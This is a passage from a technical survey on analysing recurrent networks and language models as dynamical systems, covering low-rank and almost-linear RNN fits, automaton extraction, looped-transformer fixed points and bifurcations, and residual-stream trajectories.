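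Most trained networks do not have low rank either. *Extracting computational mechanisms from neural data using low-rank RNNs* (Valente, Pillow and Ostojic, 2022) therefore fits a low-rank network to a trained network's activity, adjusting m, n and I until each model neuron reproduces the activity of the corresponding neuron in the original. In one task, the network received two noisy signals and a cue, and had to report the average sign of the cued signal. A rank-one model reproduced the trajectories accurately and did the task when connected to the original output weights. When the original weight matrix was instead cut down to its strongest patterns, it had to keep four or five of them to do as well.

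The model also predicted how silencing neurons would affect the original network. It contained two groups of neurons, and each cue made one group more responsive and the other less. Silencing either group in the model spoiled performance in only one context, a different one for each group. Valente and colleagues got the same result when they silenced the same neurons in the original network. They could not have identified these groups from the original network's weights. This match is the best evidence in this section that a reduced model can explain a large network.

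The smaller model supports predictions about groups of neurons, but probably not about single connections. In a check on networks whose true weights had low rank, the fitted models matched the trajectories with R² between 0.91 and 0.98, while the fitted weights correlated with the true ones at 0.39 to 0.57. Many weight matrices produce the same trajectories. When Valente and colleagues compared only the part of the weights that, in their theory, affects the dynamics, the correlation was at least 0.93 in three tasks, but 0.63 in the fourth.

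Rank-one models fitted to recordings from two monkeys had R² of 0.66 and 0.57 on conditions left out of the fit. In one monkey's model, 570 of the 727 neurons had small weights, and silencing them hardly affected the model's performance. That silencing the same neurons in the monkey would also have little effect remains a prediction.

The rank a network needs depends on its task. When the task was to recall the K-th last of a series of random pulses, the necessary rank grew linearly with K. Later versions of the method relax other assumptions. *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* adds noise to the model's own dynamics so that the model can reproduce differences between repeated trials. *A Factorized Low-Rank RNN Framework for Uncovering Independent Neural Latent Dynamics* (2025) is designed to find variables that evolve independently, which would let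 an analyst study each with its own phase portrait.

### Networks that are linear almost everywhere

The piecewise-linear networks that SCYFI searches have 2ᴹ linear regions, where M is the number of units. *Almost-Linear RNNs Yield Highly Interpretable Symbolic Codes in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (Brenner, Hemmer et al., 2024) keeps the M units but makes only P of them nonlinear, which reduces the number of regions to 2ᴾ. A network with 20 units, two of them nonlinear, has four regions instead of about a million. The linear units give the model enough dimensions to separate trajectories, and the nonlinear units produce the behavior that a linear system cannot.

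Training fits the model to a recorded time series, which could come from a network, a heart or an equation. The analyst then gives each region a symbol and records the symbols of the regions a trajectory visits, in order. The one-unit example from the previous section multiplies z by 0.5 if it is negative and by −0.5 if it is positive, then adds 1. Starting at −3, z goes to −0.5, 0.75 and 0.625, and approaches ⅔. If 0 marks the negative region and 1 the positive one, the sequence is 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, with 1 repeating from then on.

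The endless run of 1s corresponds to the fixed point. Brenner and colleagues proved that this correspondence always holds, provided that no trajectory runs off to infinity and no eigenvalue in any region has size exactly 1. A trajectory settles on a fixed point if and only if its symbols end in one repeated symbol, and on a cycle if and only if they end in a repeating block. It is irregular if and only if the symbols never start repeating. An analyst can therefore replace the state space with a graph that has a node for each region and an arrow for each possible move between regions. The graph leaves out the state's position within a region and its speed.

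These theorems connect the fitted model to its own symbols. Brenner and colleagues test separately whether the model resembles the original system, by comparing long simulations with the data. They compare how often each part of the state space is visited and how strongly each frequency appears. They avoid a point-by-point comparison because two copies of the same chaotic system soon diverge. By these measures, the models recovered the simplest known piecewise-linear descriptions of two standard chaotic systems, Lorenz's and Rössler's.

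The analyst has to choose P, and very small values are hard to train. Tamura and Tanaka (2026), in *From Redundancy to Minimality*, start with a larger P and shrink it:

1. They train a "parent" network with ten bent units and record which regions it visits.
2. They straighten one bent unit at a time, which merges neighbouring regions, and reject any merger that would put two fixed points in the same region.
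3. They retrain the reduced network, using the parent's activity as a guide.

A linear region can hold at most one isolated fixed point, so a piecewise-linear model needs at least Q regions to reproduce Q isolated fixed points. If the reduced network reproduces all Q and visits exactly Q regions, it uses the fewest regions possible, and such proofs of minimality are rare.

Reduction helped most when a few nonlinear units were enough. On a chaotic system with five fixed points, 82% of attempts gave a minimal model, compared with about 23% for small networks trained directly. On a system with nine fixed points, the success rates were 8% and 3%. Search time depends on the number of nonlinear units and hardly at all on the total number of units. Building the full set of reductions took a median of 0.2 seconds with ten nonlinear units and 10.2 seconds with fourteen, so the method could handle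 a network with many neurons only if few of them needed to be nonlinear. Brenner and Koppe (2026), in *Uncovering the Computational Roles of Nonlinearity in Sequence Modeling Using Almost-Linear RNNs*, found that networks with few nonlinear units often do as well as fully nonlinear ones when data are scarce or the task requires switching between linear regimes.

### Linear operators fitted to trajectories

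A nonlinear system can become linear if we track more quantities. Suppose that at each step x becomes 0.9x and y becomes 0.5y + x². The x² term makes the rule for y nonlinear. If we also track s = x², then s becomes 0.81s and y becomes 0.5y + s, so all three rules are linear. Koopman's 1931 theory generalises this to any system, though it may require tracking infinitely many functions of the system's state.

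A finite list of functions often gives only an approximation. For example, the end state of the self-exciting neuron with b = −4 jumps from 0.17 to 7.83 as its starting state passes 4. In a linear system whose trajectories all converge, the end state depends continuously on the starting state, so no finite list of continuous functions that includes y can reproduce the neuron's behavior exactly. A linear rule that leaves two different states unchanged must also leave every mixture of them unchanged, so it cannot distinguish a system with two resting states from one with a continuous range of them.

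Linear fits are more useful for comparing networks. In 2023 Ostrow and colleagues proposed dynamical similarity analysis, which *Comparing noisy neural population dynamics using optimal transport distances* (2024) describes. The analyst joins each recorded state to several earlier ones, keeps the main directions in which these longer lists vary, and fits a matrix A that predicts the next list from the present one. Including the past helps a linear rule to capture nonlinear motion, but the analyst has to tune how far back to go. The distance between two networks X and Y is then

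min over C of ‖A_X − C A_Y C⁻¹‖

where C ranges over all rotations and reflections, and the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A distance of zero means that one matrix is the other seen from a different angle. The comparison keeps growth rates, decay rates and frequencies, and discards which neurons do what. Because C may be a reflection, a network whose activity circles clockwise is at distance zero from one whose activity circles anticlockwise at the same speed.

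This makes it possible to compare many networks without drawing any of them. *Phase codes emerge in recurrent neural networks optimized for modular arithmetic* (2023) calculates the distance between every pair of trained networks and maps them in two dimensions, with similar networks close together. The same procedure could address Beer's open question of whether other agents evolved to catch circles work the same way as the one he analysed. It would sort the agents into groups, but somebody would still have to explain one member of each.

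A smaller model fitted only to an evolved agent's neural activity can also include dynamics that come from the agent's changing inputs. For example, if a neuron with no recurrent connections smooths an oscillating sensor signal, a linear rule fitted to its activity alone will contain an oscillation that the network cannot produce on its own. *BRAID* (2025) describes the same error in models of brain recordings, where the dynamics of unmeasured inputs can be mistaken for the brain's own.

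InputDSA, a version for driven networks, fits two matrices:

V(t + 1) = A V(t) + B s(t)

Here V is the network's state and s its input. A describes how the state evolves without input, and B how the input affects it. As *Analyzing the Dynamics of WSBM-based Echo State Networks using InputDSA* explains, the method compares two networks through their controllability matrices, which list the effect of an input one step later (B), two steps later (AB), and so on. It reports separate distances for the networks' own dynamics and for the effects of their inputs. The study applies the method to networks that control agents, where s contains the agent's latest observation and its previous action and reward. *Beyond DSA* (2026) instead compares systems by conjugacy, based on whether a reversible change of coordinates turns one system's trajectories into the other's.

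### Finite automata and the observer's partition

A finite automaton has a list of states and a rule that gives the next state for each input symbol. An automaton with two states can check whether a string contains an even number of 1s by changing state at every 1. In the early 1990s, researchers tried to extract automata from recurrent networks that had learned to classify strings. They ran the network on many strings, grouped its states into regions, treated each region as one automaton state and recorded the moves between them.

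Kolen (1993), in *Fool's Gold*, objected that the automaton can result from how the states are grouped. Two states of an automaton count as the same only if they lead to the same outputs for every possible future input, but two nearby states of a network may lead to different outputs. In Kolen's example, a three-neuron network starts from 1,000 states inside a ball of radius 0.01. After seven steps, some of these states give one output and some the other, and after fifty steps they have spread over the whole attractor. However small the regions are, states in the same region eventually separate, so the extracted machine's transitions look random even though the network is deterministic.

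Kolen's second example is a dot on a turning wheel. An observer looks at regular intervals and writes "l" if the dot is on the left and "r" if it is on the right. Each record is a run of r's followed by a run of l's, and the two runs differ in length by at most one. The records from wheels of all speeds form a context-free language that no finite automaton can recognise, because checking it requires counting the r's without limit. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead of two, the same wheels produce a context-sensitive language, which is a harder class. Kolen concluded that how complex a computation looks depends on the observer as well as on the system. The example needs the whole collection of wheels, since a single wheel at a fixed speed produces at most three different records from two regions. It still shows that the choice of regions can change the class of the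 language.

The objection has much less force if the regions come from the network's own dynamics. Manolios and Fanelli (1994), in *First-Order Recurrent Neural Networks and Deterministic Finite State Automata*, observed that networks trained for long enough can become true finite automata because of their attractors. The feeding circuit is close to this because its two resting states and their basins are properties of the network. It behaves as a two-state machine if each signal lasts long enough for the state to cross the basin boundary and settle. Differences between states in the same basin shrink over time, whereas in Kolen's chaotic network they grow.

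Das and Mozer grouped the network's activity into clusters during training, so that the clusters served as states. This gives a clean automaton but changes the network, so it does not explain one that already exists. *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*, by Jacobsson, Frank and Federici, uses their method CrySSMEx to extract machines whose transitions can have probabilities. When network states in the same region separate, the extracted machine represents this as an uncertain transition.

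Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, revise the regions as they build the automaton. Their program proposes an automaton and compares it with a rough division of the network's states. If the two give different results for a string, the program runs the network on it, then either corrects the automaton or, if the division was too coarse, refines the division. The regions only help to find mistakes, and the network's outputs determine what the automaton should do. This answers Kolen's second objection fairly well, but a successful search establishes only that the automaton and the network give the same outputs on the strings examined. It doesn't show how the network produces them, and if the network counts without limit, no finite automaton can match it on every string.

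### Following information instead of states

Williams and Beer described evolved agents without relying on the geometry of state space. Each agent sees two falling objects of different sizes, one after the other, and has to catch the second if it is smaller than the first and avoid it otherwise. Some agents depended heavily on their bodies to make the comparison, and others did it largely inside the network. Beer outlined the project in a talk at the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in the Sciences, *information and dynamics in brain body environment systems*.

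The analysis uses mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. If the first object has eight equally likely sizes, knowing its size provides three bits. A neuron whose output only separates the four smaller sizes from the four larger ones provides one bit. Calculating mutual information for each neuron at each moment shows when information about the first object enters the network, where it stays while the agent waits, and when it combines with information about the second object.

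The work grows only in proportion to the size of the network for single neurons, but it grows exponentially for groups, because the analyst must estimate a probability for every joint state. The grid over Beer's agent also grows exponentially.

The description also leaves out the mechanism, because a neuron can carry information that the rest of the network never uses. In Fitzpatrick's agent, a neuron's correlation with the object's width did not show whether the neuron mattered. Information flow is therefore a good way to decide where to intervene, but the intervention is needed to explain the mechanism. Williams and Beer combined information flow analysis with a dynamical analysis of the same agents.

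### When the kinds of match come apart

In recent work, some small models match a network in one respect and fail in another. Tamura and Tanaka tested their reduced networks on two-bit and three-bit versions of Sussillo and Barak's memory task. They compared the fixed points with an ideal grid, where each bit is at −1, 0 or +1. All the networks they compared had the stable memories at the corners of the grid, but they differed in how many of the ideal saddles they had.

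| Task | Small networks trained directly | Larger parent networks | Reduced and retrained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two bits | 30% | 37% | 55% |
| Three bits | 24% | 28% | 41% |

The reduced networks came closest to the ideal grid, but they generally made more errors on the task than their parents. They also had ideal saddles that their parents lacked. Saddles determine which path the state takes from one memory to another, so the reduced networks are partly wrong as explanations of their parents. Trained networks do not necessarily follow the grid. Sussillo and Barak's network, for example, had more saddles with a single unstable direction than the three-bit grid has.

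A reduced network can also match a system's long-run motion without recovering its fixed points. On the chaotic Dadras system, the reduced networks reproduced the shape of the attractor better than small networks trained directly, but only 22% of the true fixed points had a counterpart in the right place. The parent networks also missed some. A trajectory that seldom passes near a fixed point provides little information about where that point is.

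A smaller model can also match the network under familiar conditions and fail under new ones. A low-rank model of Hawes and Nolan's navigating agents, fitted to trials at ordinary speeds, would probably leave out the many weak patterns of connections that correct errors and predict less accurately at unusual speeds. An analyst can check for this by testing the model on conditions left out of the fit, as Valente and colleagues did with the monkeys.

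An evolved agent allows a stricter test, which none of these studies of fitted models carried out. The analyst could replace the agent's network with the small model and let the agent act. A model fitted to recorded inputs only has to respond correctly to those inputs. If it controlled a body, its small errors would change how the agent moves and therefore what its sensors detect next, so a model that fits the recordings closely might still miss the circle. If the agent performed as well as before, the analyst could then cut a connection or silence a group of neurons in both versions and see whether they fail in the same way.

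## Which obstacles affect today's recurrent language models?

Language models are far larger than the networks described so far, which have at most a few thousand neurons. They read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predict the next token. Most are transformers, whose central operation, attention, lets the calculation for each token use every earlier token directly. A standard transformer therefore needs no recurrent state, but some current models contain recurrence in one of two forms.

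A language model that is recurrent over text keeps a fixed-size state and updates it once per token, much as a CTRNN's state changes with its sensor signals. State-space models such as Mamba and gated linear recurrences such as Gated DeltaNet work this way. A model that is recurrent over depth, or looped transformer, applies the same layers repeatedly to the same text before it predicts the next token.

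### Which released models are recurrent?

Several large released models use recurrence over text, usually mixed with attention because a fixed-size state can't hold every detail of a long text. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) lists Jamba and Nemotron-H, which contain Mamba layers; Qwen3-Next and Qwen3.5, which contain Gated DeltaNet layers; and MiniMax-01 and Kimi Linear, which use related designs. *SpectralShift* (2026) gives an overlapping list and adds that such models often support texts of up to a million tokens. According to *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026), the recurrent layers in these hybrids help determine what to retrieve from the earlier text, and the attention layers then retrieve it.

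The looped language models that researchers have analysed are smaller, with at most 3.5 billion parameters. Developers of many closed models do not publish the architectures, so outsiders can't tell whether those models use either form.

### One fixed point for each token

In a Mamba layer, each state variable x changes at every token by the rule

x ← ax + b

The numbers a and b depend on the layer's input but not on x, and the state variables in a layer do not affect one another. If the same token arrives at every step, a and b stay constant, and x has one fixed point, at b/(1 − a). Each step multiplies the distance between any two values of x by a, so if a lies between 0 and 1, x approaches that point from every starting value.

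Mamba's design guarantees this condition. It sets a = e^(−rΔ), where r is a decay rate and Δ is a step size calculated from the input. *Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners* (2024) explains that the model stores the logarithm of r, so r is positive whatever number training produces. Δ is also positive, so a stays between 0 and 1.

The next layer receives a nonlinear function of x. Suppose the first layer follows x ← 0.5x + 1 and settles at 2, and the second receives w = tanh x and follows y ← e^(−w)y + w. The second layer's rule changes until x settles, then stays at y ← 0.381y + 0.964, which takes every starting value to about 1.56. The third layer then receives a constant input and settles in the same way, as does each layer after it. (A Mamba layer also mixes in the last few tokens, but these soon become identical when one token repeats.) No layer sends anything back to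 an earlier one, so the eigenvalues of the whole stack's Jacobian are the values of a in all its layers, plus some zeros from the mixing. An analyst can therefore establish the stability of thousands of dimensions without a search.

The same reasoning applies to ordinary text. If a stays below 1 by a fixed margin, two copies of the stack that read the same text from different starting states converge, first in the lowest layer and then in each layer above, so the stack has echo index 1 for every text. *Regularity and Stability Properties of Selective SSMs with Discontinuous Gating* (2025) derives conditions for stability under persistent input in a broader class of state-space models, and describes them as strong.

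A stack like this can't store a memory the way the feeding circuit does. Its memories fade, though they can do so slowly. With a = 0.999, a difference between two states halves every 693 tokens, and the layer can slow the fading further by making Δ small for tokens that don't matter.

The argument depends on three conditions that real models can violate:

- **Every part of the state must fade.** DeltaNet, the predecessor of Gated DeltaNet, overwrites the memory entry that matches the current token and leaves the others alone. If one token repeats, the other entries never change, so the layer has a continuous range of resting states. Gated DeltaNet adds a forgetting factor, and the old entries fade as long as that factor stays below 1.
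- **The stack must contain no attention.** An attention layer weights each earlier token in proportion to e raised to a score. If one early token scores 10 points above a token that repeats, it carries as much weight as about 22,000 copies of the repeated token. Two different openings can therefore keep a hybrid model in different states for a very long time.
- **The outputs must not return as inputs.** Take one linear unit, x ← 0.5x + u. If its own output determines the input, with u = tanh(2x), the unit has stable states at about 2 and −2 and an unstable one at 0.

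A language model violates the last condition whenever it generates text, because each token it produces becomes part of its input. Several attractors are then possible. But *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) notes that the loop also includes a random choice of token and an experimenter-chosen rule for updating the text. It therefore treats measures such as recurrence and finite-time growth rates as diagnostics, not as proof of attractors.

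### Looping over the same text

In a looped transformer, the state after pass i is

sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁)

where e is the processed text and R is the block of layers that repeats. The text stays the same throughout the loop, so the rule does too. The frozen-input portrait, only an approximation for the circle-catching agent, is exact here, and fixed points, cycles and basins have their usual meaning.

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built Huginn, a model of this type with 3.5 billion parameters. It has eight distinct layers, four of which repeat, so 32 passes make it 132 layers deep. They started the state at random, recorded it after each pass, and plotted a few tokens on the first six principal components. Many tokens settled at a fixed point. Others, such as the token "3" in a question about a three-egg omelette, went into an orbit.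 A few, which they called "sliders", drifted steadily in one direction. Different starting states produced the same kinds of path.

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) measured how common these behaviours are by running four models for 128 passes on mathematics questions and calculating how far each earlier state was from the final state.

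| Model | Parameters | Passes in training | Text enters at every pass | Behaviour over 128 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 3.5 billion | 32 | Yes | Settles |
| Retrofitted Llama | 1 billion | 32 | Yes | Settles |
| Parcae | 0.77 billion | 8 | Yes | Settles |
| Ouro | 1.4 billion | 4 | No | Drifts |

In Huginn, only about 0.02% of tokens failed to settle, rising to 0.14% when a long description of the assistant's character preceded the question. Blayney and colleagues chose the thresholds for this count by inspecting trajectories, and warn that the exact percentages depend on this choice. Orbits nevertheless seem to be rare, and the plots of a few tokens gave little idea of how rare. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) notes that an orbit might support a computation or might only be a disturbance that dies away slowly.

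Whether a model settles helps predict how it behaves when run for more passes than in training. Earlier results show extra passes harm Ouro's performance but leave Huginn's unchanged or better. These models differ in many ways, so Blayney and colleagues trained versions of a 140-million-parameter Parcae that differ only in a number ρ, which multiplies the old state at each pass. Training used at most 16 passes. With ρ = 0.25, the prediction error stayed steady well beyond 16 passes, while with ρ = 1 the state kept growing and the error rose. This is good evidence that stability matters, but it does not show which questions a model will get wrong.

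### Do attractors explain wrong answers?

Researchers have studied individual errors mostly in small recursive models that solve puzzles. One of these, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, has a fast recurrent module that updates several times while the state of a slow one stays fixed (*Dynamical Systems Theory Behind a Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, 2026). In *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, Ren and Liu (2026) treated one full round of these updates as a single step and plotted the model's path through difficult Sudoku puzzles on two principal components. In some failures the state wandered, and in others it settled at a fixed point that corresponded to a wrong answer.

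For one puzzle, Ren and Liu started the model from many points on the plotted plane and found two competing attractors, one correct and one false, with a clear border between them. States nearer the correct attractor reached it in a step or two, while those nearer the false one stayed near it for many steps or forever. This is a traditional phase portrait, but it covers only one plane.

They then tried to help the model escape false attractors. They gave it several versions of each puzzle with the digits relabelled, ran copies of the model saved at different stages of training, and took a majority vote. Combined with adding easier puzzles to the training, this raised accuracy from 55.0% to 96.9%. But a vote among varied attempts can improve accuracy whatever causes the errors, so the gain is only weak evidence that false attractors cause them.

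A wrong answer may also mean that the model needs more steps. *When Recursive Models Finish Computing* (2026) reports that when two such models ran for up to their normal limit of 16 steps, more than two-thirds of their apparent failures were unfinished computations. A state that lingers near a wrong answer may therefore be passing a saddle or a slow point.

Lai, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning*, found such saddles in other recursive and looped models. They ran a model from a 200 × 200 grid of starting states on a random plane through the state space, and coloured each state by the number of passes the model needed before its answer stopped changing. The map was smooth for easy puzzles, but for hard ones it had intricate structure that persisted as they zoomed in. They call the coloured regions basins, but the regions differ in settling time, and nearly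 all the states in them reach the same answer. Slow trajectories passed near saddles that corresponded to almost correct answers, such as a Sudoku grid with a repeated digit.

The maps explain why some runs take a long time, but they don't predict errors. Lai and colleagues left out planes on which fewer than 90% of the starting states reached the model's final answer. That rule would exclude puzzles with a strong false attractor, so their results don't contradict Ren and Liu's.

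Lai and colleagues' training experiment suggests how the two pictures may fit together. They trained a small looped transformer to solve systems of eight equations in eight unknowns, each with the value 0, 1 or 2. Early in training, most of the stable fixed points were wrong answers. After about 150,000 training steps, the wrong answers lost stability and became saddles, and the model abruptly began to solve the systems. Training time acts as the bifurcation parameter here, as in Eisenmann and colleagues' study of loss jumps. Models with false attractors may not have passed this bifurcation yet, though nobody has tested that on the Hierarchical Reasoning Model.

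### A bifurcation analysis with sixteen variables

*Dynamical phase selection controls compute scaling in looped transformers* (Kim, 2026) applied ordinary bifurcation analysis to looped transformers with 16 to 20 state variables, close in number to the circle-catching agent's fourteen neurons. Each network had to decide whether a number h was positive or negative. In some trials h disappeared partway through, so the network had to hold its decision.

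Kim followed the fixed point for the wrong decision as h grew. In some networks it met a saddle and vanished in a fold. In others it lost stability through a Neimark–Sacker bifurcation or survived throughout the range tested. Among ten networks trained with identical settings but different random starting weights, five had a fold, one had a Neimark–Sacker bifurcation, one kept the fixed point, and three had only a single attractor. All ten had perfect accuracy, so their test scores did not reveal these differences.

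Near a fold, one direction u controls the timing:

u ← u + gε + cu²

Here ε is the distance of h beyond the fold, and g and c come from derivatives of the trained network. Beyond the fold only a slow point remains, and a state that starts there needs about

τ = π / (2√(gcε))

passes to escape, so a problem four times closer to the fold takes twice as long. At the same distance before the fold, the largest eigenvalue at the stable point is λ = 1 − 2√(gcε). When the two results are combined, g and c cancel:

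τ(1 − λ) = π

Kim measured an average of 3.146 in seven networks. The prediction has no fitted parameters, so this is an unusually strong test of a reduced description.

If problems are spread smoothly around the fold, the share still unsolved after N passes should fall as 1/N². Kim's fold networks followed this law, and Kim proposes looking for the same pattern in large looped models. The law failed in the network with a Neimark–Sacker bifurcation, so an analyst has to know which bifurcation a model has before predicting its computing time.

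### The four obstacles at this scale

The number of state dimensions doesn't hinder the frozen-input portrait of a pure stack of linear recurrences, because each layer's eigenvalues are available directly. For looped models, it remains a full obstacle to a complete portrait. Huginn has 5,280 state variables per token, about 377 times as many as the agent has neurons, and 528,000 for a text of 100 tokens. However, each token's state depends only on itself and earlier tokens, so once the earlier ones have settled, an analyst can study the next token's 5,280 variables on their own. A fixed-point search is feasible at that size. The Sudoku models in Lai and colleagues' study don't allow this shortcut, because all parts of the grid influence one another. The study's maps of these models show two of 49,664 dimensions.

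**Parameters.** Changing Mamba's parameters can move the fixed point for a token but can't make it split or lose stability, so the number of parameters is not an obstacle for a pure stack with fixed inputs. It becomes one again when the model generates text. The obstacle applies in full to looped models such as Huginn, whose parameters form about 6 × 10¹⁸ pairs, compared with 24,976 for a fully connected network of fourteen neurons. Kim avoided it by varying one input, and Lai and colleagues by following one training run. Kim's ten networks show that a diagram for one trained model may not apply to another with the same design and accuracy.

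**Changing inputs.** This obstacle applies fully to recurrence over text. A vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, the size of Huginn's, would give a pure stack 65,536 frozen portraits with one fixed point each. In ordinary text the next token arrives long before the slower parts of the state settle, so what the model remembers depends on the path the state takes between these points. In looped models the obstacle is absent during the passes for one token. It returns in part if the model starts each token's loop from the previous token's final state, which Geiping and colleagues tried because it saves one or two passes. The loop may also end before the state settles. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) explains that each extra pass adds computing time and, in standard implementations, memory, which gives designers a reason to stop early.

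A phase portrait is useful only if the model's dynamics have structure that can be drawn. The portrait of a pure stack of linear recurrences is a single point, which leaves out almost everything the model does with a text. Looped models have such structure only in part. In those that settle, most tokens lead to one fixed point, and its eigenvalues determine how quickly the state approaches it, but hard puzzles can produce settling-time maps too intricate to summarise with a few boundaries. Some designers now build the fixed point into the model. *Solve the Loop* (2026) replaces a set number of passes with a procedure that runs until the state has almost stopped changing, and the model answers from that state. An analyst then knows that the answer comes from an approximate fixed point, but not whether a different starting state would have led to another one.

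## Which obstacles affect transformers, and what is used in place of phase portraits?

A standard transformer has neither form of recurrence described in the previous section. It passes a text once through a stack of different layers and then predicts the next token. Researchers have still analysed transformers as dynamical systems, following either a token's internal state from one layer to the next or the text as the model adds to it. Neither approach has produced a short list of fixed points and basins like the one that explained the small evolved networks. Many researchers now look instead for features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, and trace how they affect one another.

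### Layers as time

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the token's residual stream. In Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open-weight model that Meta released in 2024, the list has 4,096 numbers and the model has 32 layers. Each layer computes a change and adds it to the stream:

hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + fₖ(hₖ, cₖ)

Here hₖ is the token's stream as it enters layer k, and cₖ stands for the streams of the earlier tokens. The change fₖ comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a network of neurons without feedback that processes each token's stream separately. After the last layer, a fixed matrix turns the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

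Each transformer layer adds its output to the residual stream, much as a computer simulates a CTRNN by repeatedly adding a small change to the present state. Researchers can therefore treat the layer number as time and the successive values of the stream as a trajectory. But each layer has its own weights, so the rule changes at every step, and *Chaos in reason* (2026) classifies the motion as non-autonomous. The trajectory also ends after a fixed number of steps.

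An attractor is defined by a system's long-run behavior, and a stack of 32 layers has no long run. Suppose the residual streams of two tokens are single numbers, 1 and −1, and each layer moves both numbers a tenth of the way to their average. After 32 layers, the gap between them shrinks from 2 to about 0.07. If more layers did the same, the numbers would converge, but if a 33rd layer multiplied both by 50, the gap would grow to about 3.4. Describing the model's attractors therefore requires an assumption about layers that don't exist.

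Geshkovski and colleagues (2023) studied a mathematical version of this merging. According to *Truth as a Trajectory* (2026), they modelled tokens as interacting particles that gather into clusters as depth increases. The three assumptions in *Latent Trajectory Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2025) are that attractors exist, that trajectories are smooth, and that they move on a low-dimensional surface.

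Without such assumptions, one can still measure how much a disturbance shrinks by the last layer. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B in *Transformer Dynamics*. They took the stream of one sentence's last token and replaced it, at a chosen layer, with points from a grid on the first two principal components. Replacements at layers 7, 15 and 23 mostly returned close to the original path. Replacements at the start often ended far from it, and those at layer 31 ended even further away. They called the recovery attractor-like. The failure at layer 31 may simply be because almost no layers remained to correct the disturbance. The experiment used one sentence and disturbed only two of 4,096 dimensions, and they acknowledge that such large jumps may not represent the model's response to subtle changes.

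They also drew a phase portrait for each of the 4,096 coordinates, with its value on the horizontal axis and its rate of change across layers on the vertical axis. They recorded two states per layer on 1,000 passages. The curves made about 10.7 turns on average over the 64 states, and about zero when the order of the layers was shuffled. They compared the curves to unstable periodic orbits. But any quantity that rises and falls tends to turn clockwise in such a plot, because it moves right while its rate of change is positive and left while it is negative. A periodic orbit also requires the same rule at every step, and here the rule changes from layer to layer. The turning is therefore good evidence that the coordinates fluctuate in an orderly way, but weak evidence of cycles.

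Other studies have asked whether the shape of the trajectory shows what the model is computing. *Truth as a Trajectory* found no measure of motion chosen in advance that worked across models and datasets, although a classifier trained on the trajectories could judge whether reasoning was valid. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) reports that the motion is not enough to determine the computation. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) found that reasoning trajectories oscillate to the same degree regardless of subject or scale, and attributes this to the transformer architecture. If that is right, the oscillation tells us little about how a model answers a particular question.

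### Text as the state

The other approach follows the model while it generates text. The model adds a token, reads the longer text and adds another, so the state is the whole text so far. The same rule applies at every step, which avoids the problem that layers have different weights.

The state space is discrete and enormous. With a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, there are 65,536¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁴⁸¹, texts of 100 tokens. A text that grows by one token at each step never returns to an earlier state, so there are no fixed points or cycles, just as there were none in Beer's system with its falling object. Fixed points and cycles are possible only if something keeps the text from growing, such as a window that drops the oldest tokens.

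Random sampling creates a further difficulty. If every token has some chance of being chosen, however small, the model can eventually get from any window of text to any other. The process then has a single long-run distribution over texts and no separate basins, so "attractor" has to mean a group of texts that the process seldom leaves. Many programs exclude the least likely tokens, which can bring separate basins back.

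In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) kept the state small by giving the model only its own last paraphrase at each step. They started from human-written sentences, asked eight models to paraphrase them for 15 rounds, and kept the most probable of ten candidates in every round. Each paraphrase resembled the one from two rounds earlier more than the one from the previous round, so the text alternated between two groups of similar wordings.

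They measured the effect with

τ = 1 − average of d(Tᵢ, Tᵢ₋₂)

where Tᵢ is the text after round i and d is the share of characters that must change to turn one text into the other. An exact two-step cycle gives τ = 1. For English sentences, τ ranged from 0.60 for Llama 3 70B to 0.86 for Qwen2.5 7B among the models that include GPT-4o at 0.81. A text that stops changing altogether also gives τ = 1, and two paraphrases of one sentence always share some wording, so τ alone can't establish a cycle. The better evidence is the table of differences between all pairs of rounds, which has alternating light and dark bands.

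The alternation persisted when Wang and colleagues switched between four prompts or four models from round to round, and it also appeared in other reversible tasks, such as translating back and forth. They argue that the original text is always a valid paraphrase of its own paraphrase, and that the models assign it increasing probability. A phase portrait would include this kind of long-run regularity. But it occurs in a loop that the researchers designed, and it has not yet explained how a model answers an ordinary question.

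### Which obstacles remain?

The state still has many dimensions, but they cause a different difficulty. A text of 100 tokens gives Llama 3.1 8B 409,600 state variables at each layer. A pass through the layers has no fixed points to search for, and one run computes the entire trajectory. However, each prompt produces a different trajectory, and a trajectory of 409,600 variables is hard to interpret.

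The model's 8 billion parameters form about 3.2 × 10¹⁹ pairs, so a two-parameter bifurcation diagram would show almost nothing of the whole. Bifurcations also alter long-run behaviour, whereas the scores from a single pass change continuously with the parameters, except in models that send each token to a few of many sub-networks, where the choice of sub-networks can switch abruptly. The token with the highest score can still change abruptly in any of these models. Two tokens tie for first place on a set of codimension one, and three on a set of codimension two, so part of the geometry of bifurcation diagrams still applies without any attractors. During generation, two nearly identical runs can fall on opposite sides of such a tie and produce different texts.

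Within a single pass, the prompt stays the same from the first layer to the last, so changing input is not an obstacle. The rule changes from layer to layer, but the analyst knows all 32 rules, and they are the same for every prompt. During generation, the input grows with each token. If the text counts as the state, the model is autonomous when it runs on its own and becomes non-autonomous when a user or another program adds words.

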